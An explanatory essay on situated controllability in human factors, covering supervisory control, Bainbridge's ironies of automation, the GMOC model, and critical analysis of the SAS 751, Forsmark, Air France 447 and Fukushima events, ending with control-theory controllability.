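# Situated controllability: whether operators of automated systems have the means to intervene

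## What operators do in automated systems and what control requires

Situated controllability is the practical ability of operators to change what an automated system does from within the situation, as events unfold. An operator here is whoever is responsible for the running system, whether a pilot, a control-room team, a driver or a remote supervisor. The term comes from Patrik Stensson and Anders Jansson of Uppsala University in Sweden, who studied whether the crews in two airliner accidents and two events at nuclear power plants had the means to intervene. Operators need to know that something is wrong as well as have controls that work. A pilot may have a working control column but no idea that there is a problem, or a control-room team may know exactly what is wrong but have no valve left that it can move. The subject belongs to human factors, the study of how people and technical equipment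 fit together.

### Supervisory control

In a modern power station or airliner, a machine usually runs the process while an operator watches and sometimes steps in. Engineers call this supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, defined it as one or more people setting the starting conditions for a computer, monitoring it, occasionally adjusting it and receiving information from it, while the computer closes the control loop. To close the loop, the computer repeatedly measures the process through sensors and acts on it through motors, valves or other devices, without waiting for a human command.

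For example, traffic controllers at a railway control centre in Norrköping, Sweden, use a system named STEG to run part of the main line south from Stockholm, which has both single and double track. As Uppsala University describes it, the controller sees the traffic plan as a graph on a screen, looks for delays and conflicts, and changes the plan by moving things directly in the graph. If two trains are due on the same stretch of single track at the same time, the controller shifts one of them. STEG carries out the plan automatically at the planned time.

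A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society divides the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming the automation, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. On a quiet shift in Norrköping, monitoring may fill most of the time. Diagnosis and intervention are needed when something has gone wrong, and much then depends on them. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that supervisory control reduces the operator's part in manual control but still depends on human decisions, and that errors in those decisions can make it fail.

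Two terms describe how well placed a supervisor is to make such decisions. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening in the environment, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For example, a rail traffic controller with situation awareness sees that a train is late, understands that a brake fault is slowing it, and foresees that it will miss its meeting with an oncoming train. An operator is out of the loop when they no longer take part in control and so are slow or unable to take it back. This can happen even to an operator who watches the screen attentively, because watching doesn't provide the feedback that people get when they steer a process and see how it responds to each correction.

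### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation puts operators in this position. It covers the process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect.

She argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and inefficient will try to remove them. But designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating trouble. They also cannot automate everything, so the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and nobody may have planned much support for them. In practice, the operator monitors the automatic system and, when it fails, takes over or calls someone more experienced.

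Taking over requires manual skill. When experienced process operators move a plant to a new output level, they make very few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. With an inexperienced operator, it swings back and forth around the target. Physical skills decay without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. When he takes over, he may set the process swinging. He then has trouble telling whether a fault in the plant or his own adjustments caused the swings, and correcting them adds to his workload.

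Control also requires general knowledge of how the plant behaves and current knowledge of what the process is doing. General knowledge develops through use and feedback, and people retrieve it readily only if they use it often. They retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Operators hold current knowledge more as predictions and partly made decisions than as raw readings, and they need time to build it. Those who ran plants manually might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to rescue an automated plant at short notice does not have that time.

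Monitoring is harder than it looks. Laboratory studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Keeping a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if the computer decides faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, although the plant's owners may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

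These losses matter most when operators have to take over. By then something is probably wrong with the process, so it needs unusual actions, and operators should be more skilled and less burdened than average. But automation has left them less skilled, and they are busier because of the emergency. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

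Her argument applies to processes that someone or something must keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight. If stopping a process is simple and cheap, the automatic system can stop it and nobody has to take over. She also did not think manual control was always better. She cited experiments by Ephrath and Young in which people did better by hand with a single control loop, but better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. She suggested giving operators a short spell of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator, though simulators cannot reproduce faults that no one has foreseen.

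### How the argument has stood up

Bainbridge cited no particular accidents. In 2017, Barry Strauch compared her argument with the accident record in a review that reuses her title, *Ironies of Automation*, and adds that the ironies are still unresolved. Strauch had worked for the US National Transportation Safety Board and had taken part in several of the investigations he discussed.

His closest match is the cruise ship *Crown Princess*. The captain and staff captain had switched on an integrated navigation system and entered a sea state setting that did not suit the water the ship was in. The ship began to wander. They raised the steering limit to silence the alarms, which made the wandering worse. About 17 minutes after first engaging the system, they handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge. The turns grew, and the second mate, who knew nothing of the settings, disengaged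 the system and steered by hand, as operators learn to do when automation behaves strangely. His corrections made the swings larger. The ship heeled to 24 degrees, and 298 of the 4,454 people on board were injured. The second mate had a working wheel and the authority to use it, but his steering produced the oscillation that Bainbridge had described.

Bainbridge had also warned that automatic control can camouflage a failure by counteracting its effects, so that no trend shows until the process is beyond control. This happened on a Boeing 747SP bound for San Francisco, which lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course by steering harder and harder against the uneven thrust. Once the autopilot was no longer flying, the aircraft fell into a steep spiral dive, and the crew recovered it with seconds to spare. In the Michigan pipeline spill of 2010, the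 control centre received alarms almost at once, but for more than 17 hours its staff mistook the rupture for a harmless gap in the flow. They ran the pumps twice, which drove more oil out through the break. They called in supervisors, who agreed with the wrong diagnosis. Bainbridge had also pointed out that a supervisor who has not kept up the relevant knowledge cannot take over either.

Strauch identified some ironies that Bainbridge had not. One is that the problem persists even after repeated accidents. Crews landing at New York in 1984, Amsterdam in 2009 and San Francisco in 2013 all relied on an automatic throttle to control their airspeed and failed to notice in time that it was not holding the speed they had chosen. Designers also supply more functions than crews can master in the training they get. The US Federal Aviation Administration observed in 2013 that in many cases "the pilots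 train themselves during unsupervised line operations". Automation can also hide a pilot's existing weaknesses. The captain of a turboprop that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had failed two qualifying flight tests before passing each on the second attempt, and he usually let the autopilot fly his instrument approaches. On that aircraft he still had to control the speed himself, and in cloud and snow he let it fall below stall speed.

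The case histories are good evidence for the mechanism but poor evidence of how often it occurs, because accident files record takeovers that failed and seldom those that went well. Strauch noted that accidents have become rarer in aviation, chemical refining and nuclear power. When Bainbridge wrote, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not unusual in the United States, while Strauch counted only two fatal commercial ones since the start of 2009 in his review. He credited more reliable hardware and software and better procedures, oversight and training, among other things. Bainbridge's argument explains why some of the remaining accidents look so alike, but it gives no ground for thinking that automation makes a system more dangerous on balance, and she did not say that it did.

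Companies have not always tried her remedies, so it is also hard to say that they have failed. The airline in the San Francisco accident, for example, required its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying. Strauch expected the underlying difficulty to last until developers can promise a system free of surprises, because until then regulators and the public will keep wanting a person at hand.

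### Four conditions for control

Bainbridge described how operators lose control. Researchers at Uppsala, including Jansson, have listed what operators need to have control. Their model, GMOC, is named after its four conditions: goals, mental models, observability and controllability. Tschirner's doctoral thesis, *The GMOC Model Supporting Development of Systems for Human Control*, sets them out as follows.

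- **Goals** are the states that the operator is trying to reach, or to keep the system in.
- A **mental model** is the operator's knowledge of the task, the process and the control environment.
- **Observability** is the means the system gives the operator to see its states and how they are changing.
- **Controllability** is the means the system gives the operator to influence those states.

Goals and mental models are in the operator's head. The other two depend on how the system is built, and their names come from control theory.

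"Controllability" has several other established meanings. In control engineering, a system has this mathematical property if suitable inputs can bring it to any chosen state. In vehicle safety, it is how likely drivers and other people involved are to avoid harm by reacting in time to a malfunction. In user interface design, it means that users keep control of the interface and of the speed and order of their interactions. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from the ISO 9241 standard. The meaning in GMOC is closest to the one in control engineering. Situated controllability is broader than all of these because it includes what the operator knows and can do as well as what the machine allows.

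Train traffic control shows how the conditions depend on each other. In *Train Traffic Control By Re-planning In Real-time*, Wikström, Kauppi and colleagues found that Swedish controllers often had to consult many separate information systems and seldom had a complete picture of the traffic. Poor observability forced them to rely on a mental model that they built from fragments and long experience and had to keep updating, which took great concentration. The Uppsala group used GMOC to guide the design of STEG, and Tschirner's thesis reports that the improved display helped controllers form more adequate mental models with less effort and make more precise traffic plans. Controllability needed further work, because a controller's new plan has limited effect if the train drivers do not know about it. The thesis therefore calls for a traffic plan that controllers and drivers share in real time.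 These findings come from the people who built both GMOC and STEG. They are decent evidence that GMOC helps designers, but weaker evidence that its list of conditions is complete.

Cort's 2020 study *We're Doing This Together* drew on about 130 hours of observation of 19 traffic controllers and 13 train drivers in Sweden. One controller told her about watching a train on the screen fall further and further behind its timetable, then phoning the driver and learning that the train had reduced speed capacity that day. The controller knew the job, wanted the traffic to flow and could re-plan it, but one condition for control was missing because the screen did not show the reduced speed capacity, which a good plan had to take into account.

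The same train would cause trouble if any other condition failed instead. Suppose it is on single track and has to meet an oncoming train at a siding. A controller who knows about the reduced speed but has not settled whether the goal is to protect this train's timetable or overall traffic flow has no basis for choosing which train should wait. A controller with a clear goal but a faulty mental model might expect the slow train to make up time between stations, as trains usually do, and plan the meeting at the wrong siding. Even a controller who gets all of this right cannot carry out the plan if the points at the siding do not respond.

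GMOC's four conditions, as the thesis states them, don't include a time limit. Cort's controller eventually got the missing fact with a single telephone call, but told her that by the time anyone detects such a problem, it can already have thrown the planning into chaos.

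## Where the concept comes from: four accidents and one question

GMOC treats controllability as something that a system offers to whoever operates it. Stensson and Jansson, in *Edge Awareness*, asked instead whether particular crews had the means to act at the moment they needed to. They studied four events. In 1991 a Scandinavian Airlines flight lost both engines shortly after taking off from Stockholm. In 2006 the Forsmark nuclear power plant, also in Sweden, lost part of its emergency power. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, and the Fukushima disaster in Japan followed in 2011.

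The paper's footers are dated 2018, but the two researchers wrote it around 2014. They cite Stensson's doctoral thesis as an unpublished manuscript from 2014 and one of their joint journal articles as still in press. The 2018 date probably comes from a later online edition.

"Situated" here means in the loop. The person acting sees the effects and judges on the spot what is worth doing. The opposite is a detached view, in which someone decides beforehand which effects are desirable. For example, a designer who installs an emergency stop has a detached view of its use, while an operator deciding whether to press it during an emergency has a situated one.

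### Situation, system and edge

In 1995, the human factors researcher Mica Endsley set out three levels of situation awareness: perceiving, understanding and anticipating. Stensson and Jansson use the term only for awareness of the surroundings, such as bad weather ahead or the loss of the external power grid. They apply the same three levels to the technical system and call this system awareness, which means knowing what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. A pilot can know where the aircraft is and what the weather is like without knowing what the autopilot is about to do.

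Edge awareness, their own concept, is a sense of how the situation and the system together are approaching a performance edge, the boundary beyond which nobody can bring the system back to safe operation. Operators gain this sense by taking part in control. One of their examples is a ship, which needs a certain speed through the water before its rudder will steer it. In their view, only someone who is steering understands how close the ship is to losing the ability to steer, even though anyone can write down the speed, the current and the rudder angle.

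They support this with the philosophical idea of emergence, that a whole can have properties nobody could predict or deduce from its parts. They argue that edge awareness depends on the other two kinds of awareness but is more than their sum. They conclude that researchers cannot divide it into levels or measure it the way they measure situation awareness.

If they are right, controllability and awareness depend on each other, because operators need a way to steer to develop a feel for the edge, and they need that feel to know when to steer.

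The two researchers chose two events from aviation and two from nuclear power, one older and one more recent in each industry. Nobody died in the two older events. For each event, they took an official or industry report, separated the story of what happened from the investigators' explanation, and then re-explained the event in their own terms. They recorded in a table whether the crew had reached each level of situation and system awareness. They then asked whether the crew had seen the performance edge coming, and whether it had situated controllability, "that is, did they have means to intervene?"

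### SAS flight 751

Scandinavian Airlines (SAS) flight 751 took off for Copenhagen on the morning of 27 December 1991 with 129 people on board and clear ice on its wings. The aircraft, an MD-81 with an engine on each side of the tail, had stood outdoors overnight with very cold fuel in its wing tanks. A technician noticed ice at about two in the morning, but no instruction required him to tell the mechanic who would prepare the aircraft for departure. De-icing did not remove the ice. At lift-off it broke away, went into both engines and bent the fan blades.

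*Air Traffic Accident on 27 December 1991 at Gottrora, AB county* (Swedish Board of Accident Investigation, 1993) times events from rotation, when the pilot raises the nose to take off. At 25 seconds the right engine began to surge, which means the air in its compressor repeatedly reversed direction with a bang. Surging normally stops if the pilot reduces power far enough, while more power makes it worse. The left engine began to surge at 64 seconds, but the pilots never noticed. The right engine broke up at 76 seconds and the left one two seconds later. The captain glided down through cloud and landed in a field near the village of Gottröra, four minutes and seven seconds after rotation. The fuselage broke into three pieces, but everyone survived.

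An automatic function later named Automatic Thrust Restoration (ATR) had been increasing the engines' power throughout. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-81*, the US aviation regulator's web page of lessons from the accident, explains that many airlines reduced thrust sharply after take-off to limit noise. If an engine then failed, the aircraft might sink, so ATR was designed to restore thrust without waiting for the pilots. It activated when the two engines differed enough in both pressure ratio and fan speed to indicate a failure. The first surge produced such a difference. A single clutch drove both throttle levers, so ATR advanced the surging engine's throttle along with the healthy one's. Its designers had assumed that extra throttle on a failed engine would do no damage.

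SAS did not use the noise procedure, and nobody at the airline knew that ATR existed, although the manufacturer's manuals described it, partly under a heading about noise abatement. No lamp showed that it was active, so the pilots could have noticed it only from small changes on the instrument panel and the slow movement of the levers.

About 18 seconds after the first surge, the captain pulled the right lever back by roughly 10% of its travel. ATR had already pushed it forward by 7%, so it ended up only 3% below its original setting. When he let go, the lever began to creep forward again.

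Stensson and Jansson conclude that the crew did not see the edge coming but did have situated controllability, because the pilots could override the automation by moving the levers by force. An override is an operator's input that replaces or cancels what the automation is doing. The captain's override worked only while his hand was on the lever. The Swedish Board of Accident Investigation noted that the aircraft had a better one, a switch on either throttle lever that would have cut out the automatic system at once. The captain had no reason to press it because he did not know that the system was moving the levers.

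He also had very little time. In a simulator trial, reaching the first action on the emergency checklist took about as long as the engines had lasted after the first surge. The investigators recommended that pilots learn the first actions by heart. The FAA responded with an airworthiness directive whose instructions are short enough to memorise: disengage the automatic throttle, reduce thrust on the affected engine, and shut it down if the surging continues.

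The investigators named the airline's inadequate routines for removing clear ice as the cause, and listed ATR and the pilots' lack of training in engine surges as contributory factors. Stensson and Jansson instead say that ice triggered the emergency, but the aircraft crashed because the pilots could not keep the damaged engines running. Birds can damage engines in the same way, as they did before an airliner ditched in the Hudson River in 2009, and de-icing would not prevent that.

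There is good evidence that the crash was avoidable in the air. The investigators thought that both engines would probably have survived if thrust had been reduced enough on the right engine and left unchanged on the left. However, they could not establish whether the captain's own reduction would have been enough without ATR's interference. The ice was still just as much a cause, since the accident needed both the ice and the rising thrust, and the Board's recommendations dealt with both.

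### Forsmark

The Forsmark event began at 13:20 on 25 July 2006, when an incorrect switching operation in the high-voltage yard outside the plant caused a short circuit. For this event, Stensson and Jansson used a report by KSU (2007), a training company owned by the Swedish nuclear operators, and warned that the report might be slightly biased. Readers can check it against several accounts from outside the industry.

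The Forsmark 1 reactor cut itself off from the main grid. Voltage inside the plant dropped and then jumped to about 120% of normal, according to the event notice reproduced by the Laka Foundation, a nuclear energy archive. The plant had four parallel emergency power systems, each with a battery-backed supply and a diesel generator. The jump knocked out the battery-backed supply in two of them. All four diesels started, but each needed power from its own battery-backed supply to connect to the plant, so two of them ran without supplying any power.

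A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and its cooling pumps need electricity. Two of the four systems were enough to run the pumps. But the operators had lost many of their displays, including those that would have confirmed the position of half the control rods. They inferred from the neutron detectors that the reactor had shut down. The water fell to 1.9 metres above the top of the core. After 22 minutes they restored power by hand to the two dead systems, which brought the displays back. After 45 minutes the shift manager could record that the reactor was safe and stable.

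The accounts disagree about what the operators connected. KSU wrote that they connected the two idle diesels, and Stensson and Jansson repeat this. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status of OECD/NEA Country Regulatory Responses to the Forsmark-1 Event* (2011), they reconnected power from outside the plant. The agency's version is more likely. The event notice matches it and gives the exact route, through the plant's 6-kilovolt system, which the outside supply was already feeding.

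A more important disagreement is about whether anyone had planned for such an intervention. In their table, Stensson and Jansson write that the crew had situated controllability, though "not intentionally", because additional manual means happened to be there and long experience at the plant led the staff to use them. According to KSU, the operators followed written emergency procedures and recognised the situation from similar simulator exercises. KSU provides simulator training, so it has an interest in praising it. But Duchac and Noël (2011), in *Disturbances in the European Nuclear Power Plant Safety Related Electrical Systems*, a paper from the European Commission's research centre, also wrote that the staff restored power in line with the emergency procedures. Although nobody had foreseen this fault, someone had planned for a loss of power by writing instructions and giving the control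 room a way to reconnect the supply.

The two researchers also go too far in saying that human intervention saved the situation. The automatic systems kept the core cooled throughout. Swedish plants follow a 30-minute rule, under which operators may act in the first half hour of an incident but the plant must not depend on their doing so. Human action would have mattered far more if the fault had spread. The plant's owner and the Swedish nuclear regulator, SKI, estimated that if no diesel had come on line and the reserve grid had also been down, the operators would have had to find power within 40 to 60 minutes.

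SKI's response gives the concept some support. The electricity exchange Nord Pool (2006) published SKI's conditions for restarting the plant. They required, among other things, that control-room displays keep working when power fails and that operators be able to control the plant's gas turbine from the control room. Duchac and Noël describe that turbine as the power source of last resort. SKI thus asked for better information and one more means to intervene, as well as sturdier equipment. SKI wrote in *Safety and radiation protection at Swedish nuclear power plants 2006* (2007) that the incident had significantly affected attitudes to how reliably safety systems work.

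The event also fits the two researchers' complaint about calculative models, their term for models that treat safety as something settled in advance by calculation. The plant's safety analysis had covered a loss of external power together with the failure of one emergency system, but the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency pointed out that the actual event was more serious.

### Air France 447

The pilots of Air France flight 447 had manual control of their aircraft for the last four minutes and 23 seconds of the flight. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at about 35,000 feet in the early hours of 1 June 2009. Stensson and Jansson retell the accident from the final report of the BEA, the French investigation authority. At 02:09:40 UTC the cockpit recorder recorded the sound of ice crystals hitting the aircraft. The crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Twenty-five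 seconds later the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust, and the flight controls changed to a mode without their normal protections.

The aircraft began to roll to the right. The pilot flying took the controls, corrected the roll and pulled the nose up sharply. Within ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees above the horizon, and two brief stall warnings sounded. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled completely at around that point. To recover, the pilots would have had to push the nose down into a steep dive and gain speed, which can feel like making things worse. They had enough altitude to do this for only a short time.

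At 02:13:41, below 9,000 feet, the pilot flying said he had been holding the nose up as far as it would go for a while. The captain told him not to climb. The other pilot pushed his own stick forward for 15 seconds, but the flight recorder showed that both men were steering at once at several moments. Then the pilot flying took priority and pulled up again. The recording stopped at 02:14:28, and all 228 people on board died.

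Stensson and Jansson answer "yes" in principle on controllability, because the aircraft was under manual control, but the pilots had not been taught to use that control in such conditions. The BEA had itself found their training in high-altitude manual flying and in stall recovery insufficient. Stensson and Jansson regard the BEA's chain of events, from the blocked probes to the wrong steering inputs, as a description of how the accident unfolded. They look for the cause in an aircraft design that had turned pilots into supervisors of automation.

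The cockpit recording is strong evidence that the crew did not understand what the aircraft was doing, but much weaker evidence about the design. The paper doesn't compare this crew with others who lost their airspeed readings in the same type of aircraft and flew on, so it cannot separate the effect of the design from the effects of training or these pilots' own decisions. Its claim that the pilots "willingly" stayed out of the loop because they believed the aircraft could not stall is a guess about their state of mind.

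### Fukushima

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 struck at 14:46. The three running reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically, as designed. But the shaking cut the plant off from the external grid, and a backup line could not be used because the sockets did not match. The tsunami peaked at 15:37. It destroyed emergency diesel generators, seawater cooling pumps, and the batteries at three of the six units. One air-cooled diesel generator at unit 6 kept working.

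Stensson and Jansson answer no to their question about controllability here, because the means that such conditions required did not exist. But their own account of the following days describes some means of intervening. At unit 3 the staff had some battery power until the early hours of 13 March, and at 02:42 they lost every way of getting water into the reactor. Workers then vented the reactor in extreme heat. By connecting batteries to its relief valves, they lowered the pressure enough to pump in water again. That water ran out at 12:20. On 14 March the unit 3 building exploded, wrecking hoses and fire engines that crews had set up to cool unit 2, and they had to start over. That evening the fire engines at unit 2 ran out of fuel.

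The staff at Fukushima did find means to intervene, several times, but each of them failed or ran out. The researchers counted the manual connection at Forsmark as controllability but not the batteries and fire engines at Fukushima. The obvious difference is that the Forsmark crew succeeded. If success decides the answer, asking whether operators had the means to intervene adds nothing to knowing the outcome. It would be more accurate to say that Fukushima had no lasting means of cooling its reactors without power, and that its staff improvised some that lasted for hours.

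Fukushima is also hard to call a failure of automation, and Stensson and Jansson concede that system awareness hardly matters in this case. They follow the Japanese parliament's investigation commission, which called the disaster man-made. The plant's owner, TEPCO, and the regulators had known since 2006 that a high enough tsunami could cut all power, but they treated the risk as negligible, and the regulators let TEPCO put off protective measures. The failure in controllability therefore occurred years before the tsunami, when people in offices decided which tools the operators would never need.

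### A control that exists and a control that a crew can use

The two researchers asked one question and got four different kinds of answer. Corrected against the investigation reports, the cases compare as follows.

| Event | Was there a control that would have worked? | Could the crew use it? |
|---|---|---|
| SAS 751 | Yes, the throttle levers and a cut-out switch | Hardly: the pilots did not know about ATR and had under a minute |
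| Forsmark | Yes, a manual connection to a working supply | Yes, after 22 minutes, with written procedures |
| Air France 447 | Yes, the sidestick, while there was enough altitude | No: the pilots did not recognise the stall and lacked training for it |
| Fukushima | None that lasted | Only what the staff improvised, for hours at a time |

"Having means to intervene" can refer to either column. In the narrow sense, a crew has means if some control would work for someone with the right knowledge and practice. The wide sense also requires that this particular crew could have used the control, given what they knew and had practised. Stensson and Jansson use both senses. Their table has a yes for the Air France crew in the row on situated controllability, but in the row of conclusions the same crew has "inadequate practical means for situated control".

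Situated controllability needs the wide sense, because the word "situated" adds nothing if a switch counts even when nobody in the cockpit knows what it is for. But the wide sense also lets anyone look back at a failed intervention and declare that the crew must have lacked the means. Checking each requirement separately from the outcome avoids this. The control must have acted on the machine, and the operators must have known that they needed it and had the time, skill and permission to use it. If they were somewhere else, their link to the machine must also have worked. The SAS captain's lever did act on the engine, and he had the authority to move it, but he lacked knowledge of the automation, training for a surging engine and time to look anything up.

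### How much four cases can carry

Stensson and Jansson chose four famous events whose outcomes they knew, and they worked from reports by writers who also knew the outcomes. Nobody else rated the cases independently, and the paper has no rule for deciding when a level of awareness has been reached. Some of the ratings could easily have been different. The researchers rated the SAS crew "yes" on all three levels of situation awareness, although the pilots never noticed that their left engine was surging. That rating is defensible only if the engine counts as part of the system and not of the situation. Two of the Fukushima ratings end in question marks, and the people who "knew about tsunamis" in that case are the company and the regulators, while the ratings in the other three cases concern the crew on duty.

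Edge awareness is the weakest part of the framework. The paper takes the Air France stall as proof that the crew lacked it. On that reasoning, nobody who crosses an edge can have been aware of it, and no accident could count against the theory. Yet an operator at Fukushima might have understood that the reactor was running dry and still have had no water to add. The paper's claim that researchers cannot measure edge awareness makes the problem worse, because they then cannot test whether the concept explains anything that Endsley's third level, anticipation, does not. The paper also states that crews crossed performance edges in all four cases, but at Forsmark, where two power supplies failed, the reactor never came close to a point of no return.

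These objections apply less to the question about means, because it does not depend on the theory of edge awareness. Anyone can check in the SAS flight data how far the captain moved the lever, how far ATR had already moved it and when the engines failed. One well-documented case is enough to show that a crew can have a working override and still be unable to use it, but we cannot tell from four cases how often this happens, or whether more manual control would have prevented more accidents than it caused.

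### Situated usefulness and the word "autonomous"

Controllability is one part of a larger argument in Stensson's doctoral thesis, *The Quest for Edge Awareness, Lessons not yet learned*. He thinks people judge the usefulness of technology too narrowly, by technical reasoning that ignores anything outside the equation. His alternative, "situated usefulness", also considers the context and the unpredictable. He defines it through two pairs of concepts: effectiveness with potentiality, and safety with resilience. The thesis analyses the same four events and adds three future scenarios.

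Jansson similarly objected to explaining accidents by "the human factor". In Uppsala University's 2018 *Research profile* of him, he said that closer analysis shows far more complicated causes. This helps explain why the pair reread official reports to find what the technology had made difficult for the crew.

In a companion article, the two researchers object to calling machines autonomous. They use the word in Kant's sense, in which an autonomous being sets its own rules and a heteronomous one follows rules from outside. Autonomy in this sense includes a right to be wrong, which rests on accountability and on an understanding of what matters in real life. They hold that no machine can have these qualities. In their model, six sources of confusion about such words reinforce one another, and people end up with less authority over the technology. Edge awareness is relevant because a person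 who cannot tell where a situation is heading has no basis for departing from the course a machine has set.

This argument is about concepts, and the four events hardly test it. On SAS flight 751, for example, nobody deferred to a machine because someone had called it autonomous. The function that took the engines out of the pilots' control did not get its name until the following year.

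## Predictable behaviour and the ability to intervene

Engineers at Forsmark had calculated which failures the plant could survive, but in 2006 its operators faced one that was not among them. This calculation is an example of formal predictability, which is advance assurance, from a model or calculation, that a system will stay within stated limits under stated assumptions. A system can have formal predictability without situated controllability, or the reverse.

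### How engineers make behaviour predictable

One method is verification against a specification. Engineers write down what a system must do and then show that it does so, by testing or mathematical proof. In model checking, for example, a program works through every state that a model of the system can reach and reports any that break the specification. The result covers only what the model includes. Tests at Forsmark had the same limit. A year before the incident, the plant installed new devices to disconnect its generators if the frequency dropped. Stensson and Jansson recount that the new devices, unlike the old ones, depended on the order of the three phases in the power supply. The staff did not know this, so their tests after the installation did not reveal the problem. During the incident, the generator breakers failed to open.

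Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often things will go wrong. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, trace how each would unfold depending on which safeguards work, and multiply the probabilities along each path. The results depend heavily on whether failures are independent. Suppose a plant has two backup power supplies, and each fails once in every 1,000 times the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, the supplies fail together once in a million times. But if a single voltage surge can knock out both, they fail together as often as such a surge occurs.

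A nuclear plant also has a design basis, the list of events it must withstand, such as an earthquake of a certain strength. Someone has to decide which events are too unlikely to include. Before 2011, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission told power companies that they could disregard a complete loss of power at a plant because the possibility was negligible, and then asked the companies to write the report explaining why.

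When their assumptions hold, these methods can do things that operators cannot. No crew could test thousands of combinations of faults on a running reactor, or shut one down as fast as the automatic systems at Fukushima did when the earthquake struck.

### The paradox of calculative safety

Stensson and Jansson argue that when people regard safeguards against predictable events as sufficient, they become less prepared for unpredictable ones, which are then more likely to end in disaster. The two researchers call this the core paradox of calculative safety and describe such safety as brittle.

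Stensson and Jansson apply the argument to training simulators. A simulator is useful only if it behaves much like the real plant, so its programmers must know how the plant would behave during each event that crews will practise. Before the Forsmark incident, everyone believed that the battery-backed supplies would work, so programmers would have made the simulated ones work too. If anyone had foreseen the fault, the plant would have modified the supplies or prepared its operators to reconnect the power immediately. The plant's training company later added the event to its simulators. Stensson and Jansson reply that this may have strengthened one safeguard but probably also made it more brittle.

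The Forsmark crew's experience is evidence against the simulator argument, if the training company is right that similar exercises had helped the operators. The programmers could switch off the power in the simulator without foreseeing why it would fail. Many causes lead to the same few effects, such as lost power or blank displays, so a crew that has practised coping with an effect is better prepared for causes that nobody has thought of.

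The argument is stronger when nobody knows how the machine would behave. Kwatny, Dongmo and colleagues noted in *Aircraft Accident Prevention*, a study for NASA, that until recently engineers had no accurate models of how large transport aircraft fly after a stall. A simulator without such a model can sound a stall warning, but it may teach pilots the wrong feel for how the aircraft handles afterwards.

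### Does preparation make surprises worse?

Preparing for known events might leave people as unprepared for other events as they were before. To show that it makes them less prepared, Stensson and Jansson need to explain how, and their cases suggest two mechanisms.

A safeguard can do harm in a situation its designers did not consider. On SAS flight 751, the automatic thrust function, a precaution against engine failure, did harm after ice had damaged the engines. Automation can also do harm by leaving operators out of practice, as Bainbridge described.

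But preparation can also help with events that nobody foresaw. Forsmark's spare emergency power systems were meant for failures the engineers had considered, but they were also enough to handle a double failure the engineers had not considered. At Fukushima, the harm came from deciding that the risk of a total loss of power was negligible, not from the precautions taken against smaller events.

Even where the paradox holds, preparation may be worthwhile. Suppose a plant has ten serious disturbances in a century, nine of foreseeable kinds and one that nobody could foresee. Without preparation, each has a one in ten chance of becoming a disaster, which gives an average of one disaster a century. Preparation cuts the chance to one in a hundred for the foreseeable kinds but doubles it to one in five for the unforeseen kind. The average falls to 0.29 disasters a century. Stensson and Jansson would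 be right that the plant copes worse with surprises, but it would still be much safer overall.

The same figures show why accident records can mislead. Stensson and Jansson observe that most incidents leading to accidents seem to be unpredicted. In the example, even if preparation had no effect on the unforeseen disturbance, unforeseen events would rise from a tenth of all disasters to just over half, because the precautions would have prevented most of the others. Successful preparation would therefore produce a record of mostly unforeseen accidents, whether or not it also made unforeseen events more dangerous.

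The two researchers did not compare plants or crews that had prepared in different ways, so they cannot say how often preparation does harm. Their cases support only the narrower warning that it is likely to do harm when it adds automation that acts without the operator's knowledge, when it takes away the operator's practice, or when people use it as a reason not to provide other means of intervening.

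### Controllability in control theory

Control engineers call a system controllable if some input can drive it from any starting state to any chosen final state in finite time. A system's state is the set of numbers that determines what it will do next for any given input. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough. *Controllability*, a reference page from the engineering body IEEE, credits Rudolf Kalman with formalising the idea in 1960.

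In a linear system, the state x changes according to

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

where u is the input, the matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how the input acts on it. If the state consists of n numbers, the system is controllable exactly when the matrix

[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

has rank n. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the columns point. B contains the directions in which the input pushes the state directly. AB contains those it reaches indirectly, through the system's own dynamics, and the later terms are more indirect still.

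The car's pedals change its speed directly, and its speed changes its position. If we write position first and speed second, B is (0, 1) and AB is (1, 0). These vectors are independent, so the rank is 2 and the car is controllable. If we add the steady speed of a lorry in front as a third number in the state, the rank remains 2 because the car's pedals have no effect on the lorry. The rank would need to be 3, so the car and lorry together are not controllable from the driver's seat.

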